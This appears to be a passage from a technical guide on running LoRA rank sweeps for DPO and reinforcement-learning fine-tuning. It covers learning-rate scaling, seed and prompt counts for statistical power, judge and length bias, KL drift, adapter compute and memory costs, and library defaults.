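The Adam argument should also apply to DPO, because it does not depend on which loss produces the gradient. The parameter β multiplies the DPO gradient, but Adam removes most of the effect of this scaling. The first step therefore changes the policy by about the same amount at β = 0.05 as at β = 1. The smaller β requires a much larger total change, so training with it may need more steps or a higher learning rate at every rank.

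These rules make some sweeps that used a single learning rate look fairer. Plaut's DPO runs and Xue and Mirzasoleiman's refusal training both kept α fixed, so the best rate was probably similar across the ranks within each study. An unsuitable learning rate is therefore less likely to explain the weaker safety of Xue and Mirzasoleiman's rank-64 model, unless refusal training behaves differently from the tasks that Thinking Machines and Chen and colleagues studied.

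*Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* used the same learning rate for every rank in its sweep, which may have put rank 1 at a disadvantage. If α was twice the rank throughout, as it was at rank 32, the best learning rate at rank 1 would have been about six times the best rate at rank 32.

*Structure Over Scale* reports a result that is hard to reconcile with the rules. α stayed at 32 and all ranks used the same learning rate, yet training collapsed at ranks 128 and 256. If the factor was α/r, the best learning rate at those ranks should have been nearly the same as at lower ranks. A finding by Chen and colleagues may partly explain the collapse. On Llama-3.2-1B with a factor of 1/r, training diverged at learning rates only slightly above the best one. If the shared rate in *Structure Over Scale* was already close to the point of divergence, a small difference between ranks could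 have made training collapse at the higher ones.

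## How can a practitioner run a rank sweep that can be trusted?

In a trustworthy rank sweep, the practitioner tunes the learning rate separately at each rank, retrains the best settings with new random seeds, and compares the finished models on prompts not used for tuning. The comparison also needs more prompts than most tests contain. Showing that one rank wins 52% of head-to-head comparisons rather than 50% takes about 4,900 prompts, six times as many as AlpacaEval has.

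Ranks 1, 8, 64 and 256 cover the useful range, and full fine-tuning shows whether the adapters fall short of what the data allow. A full plan takes 45 training runs:

| Stage | Runs |
|---|---|
| Four ranks at five learning rates each | 20 |
| Full fine-tuning at five learning rates | 5 |
| Four new seeds for each rank and for full fine-tuning, at the best rate | 20 |

On a smaller budget, it is better to test fewer ranks than to skip the tuning. Ranks as close as 8 and 16 are rarely worth comparing at first, because any difference between them is likely to be too small to detect. If rank 64 clearly beats rank 8, a second round can test the ranks in between.

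### Settings to fix first

The simplest scaling convention is the standard factor α/r, with α fixed at 32 for every rank. The best learning rate then changes little with rank, so the experimenter can use the same grid of learning rates throughout the sweep. Rank-stabilized scaling, or an α that grows with rank, also works if the experimenter shifts the grid to lower learning rates as rank rises. The experimenter should report the scaling convention and α.

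Batch size matters most when a sweep compares LoRA with full fine-tuning. On 10,000 reasoning examples, Thinking Machines found that LoRA fell further behind full fine-tuning as batches grew, and that raising the rank did not help. An experimenter using large batches could easily mistake this gap for a lack of capacity. Both methods did best with small batches, so a batch size of about 32 is a safe choice.

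Adapter placement needs the same care, because people comparing studies often confuse its effects with those of rank. Sidahmed and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices and Xue and Mirzasoleiman only the MLP matrices, so "rank 1" referred to different adapters in the two studies. On Llama 3.1 8B, each unit of rank adds about 1 million parameters with attention-only adapters and about 2.7 million with adapters on every weight matrix.

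The parameter count does not explain the whole difference, because Thinking Machines' attention-only adapters did worse than MLP adapters of nearly the same size. Attention-only adapters also did worse in a mixture-of-experts model (one that sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks), on a small reasoning dataset, and in reinforcement learning on mathematics. Adding attention adapters to MLP adapters did not improve results.

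One possible explanation is that attention-only adapters, whatever their rank, leave out the layers that most affect how training on one example changes the model's predictions on another. Early in training, the size of that change depends on the dot product of the two examples' gradients. The layers with the most parameters contribute most to this dot product, and in a transformer these are usually the MLP layers.

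A rank sweep should therefore put adapters on all the linear layers at every rank. Experimenters have to set this explicitly because Hugging Face's widely used PEFT library, according to its *LoRA* documentation page, adapts only the query and value matrices in each attention block by default.

For mixture-of-experts models, the practitioner must also choose a rank for each expert (one of the MLP blocks). Thinking Machines divided the total rank by the number of experts active at once, which was eight in their Qwen3 model. Under this rule, the lowest total rank a sweep of that model can include is 8, which gives each expert rank 1.

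### Learning rates and seeds

For DPO with LoRA, a sensible start would be five learning rates spaced about threefold apart: 0.000002, 0.000006, 0.00002, 0.00006 and 0.0002. This grid includes rates close to the 0.000005 that *PEFT Integration*, part of the documentation for Hugging Face's TRL training library, suggests and the 0.00005 that Plaut and two other groups used. If the best rate is at either end of the grid, the experimenter should extend it before comparing ranks.

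Testing learning rates at threefold spacing usually lowers the score only slightly. If the best rate lies inside the grid, some tested rate is within a factor of about 1.7 of it. In the Gemma experiment of Lee and colleagues, training at 1.8 times the best rate, or at the best rate divided by 1.8, lowered plain LoRA's score by about 0.7 points. Finer steps are worthwhile if the ranks differ by less than a point.

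Tuning the batch size does not replace tuning the learning rate. In the same experiment, plain LoRA's best score across three batch sizes was 11.2% with the learning rate fixed at 0.00002, compared with 20.5% when Lee and colleagues tuned the learning rate. Some tasks are less sensitive to the learning rate. In the image classification tests of *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, plain LoRA scored 90.03 at a rate of 0.0002 and stayed at about that level from 0.0001 to 0.0005.

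The number of seeds depends on how much the score varies between them. If the standard deviation between seeds is s points, detecting a true gap of δ points with 80% power at the 5% level takes about

16 s²/δ²

runs per rank. For a gap of 2 points and a standard deviation of 1, that is four runs. With the standard deviation of 2.27 that Li found in one DPO experiment, it is about 20. The formula ignores the noise from the choice of prompts and treats s as known, so the real requirement is somewhat higher. Testing on more prompts cannot make up for too few seeds. It is also worth checking that the seed changes the order of the training data, which it failed to do in Li's original code.

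### How many prompts?

In a head-to-head test, a judge compares the answers of two trained models directly. If the better one has a true win rate of p, the number of prompts needed to tell it from 50% is

n = ( 1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 √(p(1 − p)) )² / (p − 0.5)²

where 1.96 sets the 5% significance level and 0.84 sets the power at 80%. For p = 0.52, the top line is (0.98 + 0.42)², or 1.96, and the bottom line is 0.0004, which gives 4,900.

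| True win rate | 51% | 52% | 53% | 55% | 60% | 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts needed | 19,600 | 4,900 | 2,180 | 780 | 190 | 85 |

Halving one rank's advantage over another quadruples the number of prompts needed to detect it. Large effects take few prompts to detect. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which tests whether models favor their own answers when they grade medical ones, needed about 114 comparisons to detect a win rate of 65%, even with 90% power. Differences between ranks are usually much smaller, so a rank sweep usually needs many more prompts.

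Ties increase the number of prompts needed. *General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (2025) gives a test that drops ties and treats the result on each remaining prompt as a coin flip with an unknown bias. If 30% of comparisons are ties, getting 4,900 untied comparisons takes 7,000 prompts.

The number of ties can depend on how the models sample their answers. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025), competing models used the same random numbers to sample words. For an 8-bit version of one model, this produced 11% to 24% more ties against other versions of the same model, and it changed the ranking by average win rate. Adapters of different ranks on one base model are also closely related, so a sweep should use the same sampling method for every comparison and report the ties.

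Comparing each rank with an outside baseline works about as well as comparing the ranks directly when the win rates are near 50%, but not when the baseline is weak. Suppose rank 8 beats an old baseline 90% of the time and rank 64 would beat rank 8 in 55% of direct comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, rank 64 would beat the baseline 91.7% of the time. Detecting that 1.7-point gap would take about 2,400 prompts if the two ranks' results had a correlation of 0.5, while a direct comparison would take 780.

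Safety tests often give each answer a pass or a fail. For two models tested on the same prompts, with pass rates p₁ and p₂, the requirement is about 7.85 V/(p₁ − p₂)², where

V = p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) − 2ρ √( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) )

and ρ is the correlation between their results. Telling a 98% harmless rate from 96% takes about 1,140 prompts with no correlation and 600 with a correlation of 0.5. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) checked a calculation based on the same quantities against real test results. For three pairs of models with gaps of 6.3 to 10.1 points, the actual power was between 79.6% and 82.7%, close to the target of 80%.

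### Why the winning score is too high

The best score in a sweep is probably partly luck. Suppose five ranks are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors. The highest score will then be, on average, 1.16 standard errors above the true value. On AlpacaEval, with a standard error of 1.8 points, that is about 2 points. If all five ranks answer the same prompts and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the excess falls to 0.82 standard errors, or about 1.5 points.

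Tuning the learning rate also biases the sweep toward ranks that work well at many rates. A rank that performs equally well at all five rates gets five chances at a lucky score, while a rank that works at only one rate gets one. The first could gain up to 1.16 standard errors from luck, and the second would gain nothing. This bias could favor LoRA over full fine-tuning, because Thinking Machines found that LoRA worked well over a wider range of learning rates in reinforcement learning.

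Using separate prompts for tuning and reporting removes this bias. The experimenter might choose learning rates and checkpoints on 1,000 prompts, then report scores on 4,900 others. A run that turned out well because of a lucky training seed will still score well on new prompts, so the plan leaves the tuning runs out of the final comparison and uses runs with new seeds instead.

A sweep over four ranks involves six pairwise comparisons. If all four ranks are equally good and each comparison uses the 5% level, the chance of finding at least one false difference is about 20%. Dividing the 5% by six corrects for this but raises the number of prompts needed to detect a 52% win rate from 4,900 to about 7,600. A practitioner can instead choose one main comparison in advance, such as rank 8 against rank 64.

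To show that a lower rank is sufficient, the experimenter should decide beforehand how large a loss would matter and check that the confidence interval rules it out. Failing to find a difference is not enough. With 4,900 prompts, the 95% interval extends 1.4 points on each side of the measured win rate. If rank 64 wins 50.3% of comparisons against rank 8, its true win rate is probably between 48.9% and 51.7%, which rules out a 2-point advantage (a 52% win rate) for these two models. A measured win rate of 51% would not rule it out, because the interval would extend to 52.4%.

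### Judges, long answers and drift

These sample sizes assume a perfect judge. If a judge agreed with people only as often as the one Sidahmed and colleagues used for summaries, and its errors were random, a true win rate of 52% would appear as 51.1%, and detecting it would take about 16,600 prompts.

A practitioner should also have people compare answers from the ranks in question, and check how well the judge agrees with those comparisons. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) bases the effective sample size on the squared correlation between a judge's scores and people's. For a paired comparison, it uses the correlation between score differences, meaning how much higher the judge and the human raters each score one answer than the other. A judge's scores can correlate well with people's just because both are lower on hard prompts, even if the judge is poor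 at telling two ranks apart.

A judge that prefers long answers can make one rank look better than another only because its answers are longer. A sweep should report the average answer length at each rank, along with the raw and length-corrected win rates. If a higher rank's lead disappears after the length correction of Dubois and colleagues, the adapter may mainly have learned to write more. The correction can also remove a real improvement when longer answers are better because they are more complete, so a small human comparison is useful if the two win rates disagree.

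The practitioner should also compare policies at equal KL divergence from the reference model. Using the same β at every rank does not guarantee equal divergence, since Rottman and colleagues found about ten times as much drift at high ranks as at low ones. The practitioner can save checkpoints throughout each run and estimate each checkpoint's divergence by averaging log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over answers sampled from that checkpoint. Plotting win rate against divergence then gives one curve per rank.

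If the curves of quality against divergence coincide for ranks 8 and 64, the higher rank has only moved the policy further or faster along the same curve. If the rank-64 curve is higher at the same divergence, the extra rank has produced better answers. This comparison can understate the benefit of a high rank that improves quality by diverging further, so it should accompany a comparison of each rank's best checkpoint.

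### What extra rank costs

During training, extra rank adds little computation until the adapters become large. Thinking Machines count 3N² multiply-add operations per token for full fine-tuning of an N × N matrix, and 2N² + 6Nr for LoRA at rank r. LoRA saves computation because it never calculates a gradient for the full matrix. It needs 2/3 + 2r/N times as many operations as full fine-tuning, so for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix the saving disappears at about rank 683.

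The table shows this share, along with the memory needed for adapters on every weight matrix of Llama 3.1 8B. The memory figures assume 16 bytes per trainable parameter, which cover the parameter, its gradient and Adam's two running averages.

| Rank | Computation relative to full fine-tuning | Memory for adapter training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 0.04 GB |
| 8 | 67% | 0.35 GB |
| 64 | 70% | 2.8 GB |
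| 256 | 79% | 11 GB |

On the same assumption, full fine-tuning would need about 128 GB. The frozen weights and the activations take up further memory in every case.

Measurements at lower ranks agree with this. Sidahmed and colleagues found that memory use and training speed hardly changed up to rank 32, where the adapters made up less than 1% of the model's parameters. Their LoRA reward models used 43% to 74% of the peak memory that full fine-tuning used. In tests by Hounie and colleagues, going from rank 4 to rank 64 raised LoRA's peak memory from 12.84 to 13.08 GB. The time per step rose from 0.07 to 0.09 seconds, although the number of operations grew by only about 1.5%.

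Rank costs more when one server holds many adapters for different users or tasks. Hounie and colleagues measured how long it took to move adapters for Llama-2-7B from ordinary memory to the GPU:

| Adapters moved | Rank 4 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 ms | 23 ms |
| 10 | 13 ms | 216 ms |
| 100 | 144 ms | 2,272 ms |

For 100 adapters, the time grew almost in proportion to the rank and would reach about 9 seconds at rank 256 if the trend continued. Someone who serves only one adapter can merge it into the model's weights, after which the rank doesn't affect speed or memory. A small gain from rank 64 may therefore be worth having for a single model but not for a service with thousands of adapters.

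### Library defaults

TRL's training scripts use rank 16, α = 32 and a dropout of 0.05 by default. Changing only the rank leaves α at 32, which is the convention recommended above. But Hugging Face also describes α as typically twice the rank, and keeping that ratio during a sweep holds the scaling factor constant instead. Some of the library's examples use α = 32 at rank 16, while others use α = 16 at rank 32. Hugging Face's guide to *LoRA Without Regret* uses α = 16 at rank 256 for supervised training and α = 32 at rank 1 for reinforcement learning, a 512-fold difference in scaling factor.

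The guide recommends rank 256 for supervised training on datasets of typical fine-tuning size, and ranks 1 to 32 for reinforcement learning on datasets of any size. It has no recommendation for DPO. It also reports that Hugging Face replicated the rank-1 result by training SmolLM3-3B on mathematics problems for 500 steps, with a learning rate of 0.00001 for LoRA and 0.000001 for full fine-tuning. The two reward curves matched, and LoRA used much less memory. This supports using rank 1 with verifiable rewards, but the experiment covered only one rank and one learning rate per method, and it measured reward during training, not performance on new problems.

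verl's *RL(HF) algorithms with LoRA Support*, the documentation for another reinforcement learning library, recommends a rank of at least 32 and warns that very small ranks can slow convergence. It passes on a user's tests in which rank 32 nearly matched full fine-tuning on a 0.5-billion-parameter model, and rank 128 did so on a 32-billion-parameter one. These tests show that the two ranks were sufficient. Without results for lower ranks at their own best learning rates, they do not show that either was necessary.

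*LoRA (Low-Rank Adaptation)*, a page in NVIDIA's NeMo RL documentation, lists typical ranks of 4 to 64 and describes α/r as a multiplier on the learning rate. This is a fair approximation when only α changes, but it is misleading in a rank sweep with a fixed α. The best learning rates for ranks 8 and 64 are nearly the same in such a sweep, whereas treating α/r as a multiplier implies that rank 64 needs eight times the rate of rank 8.
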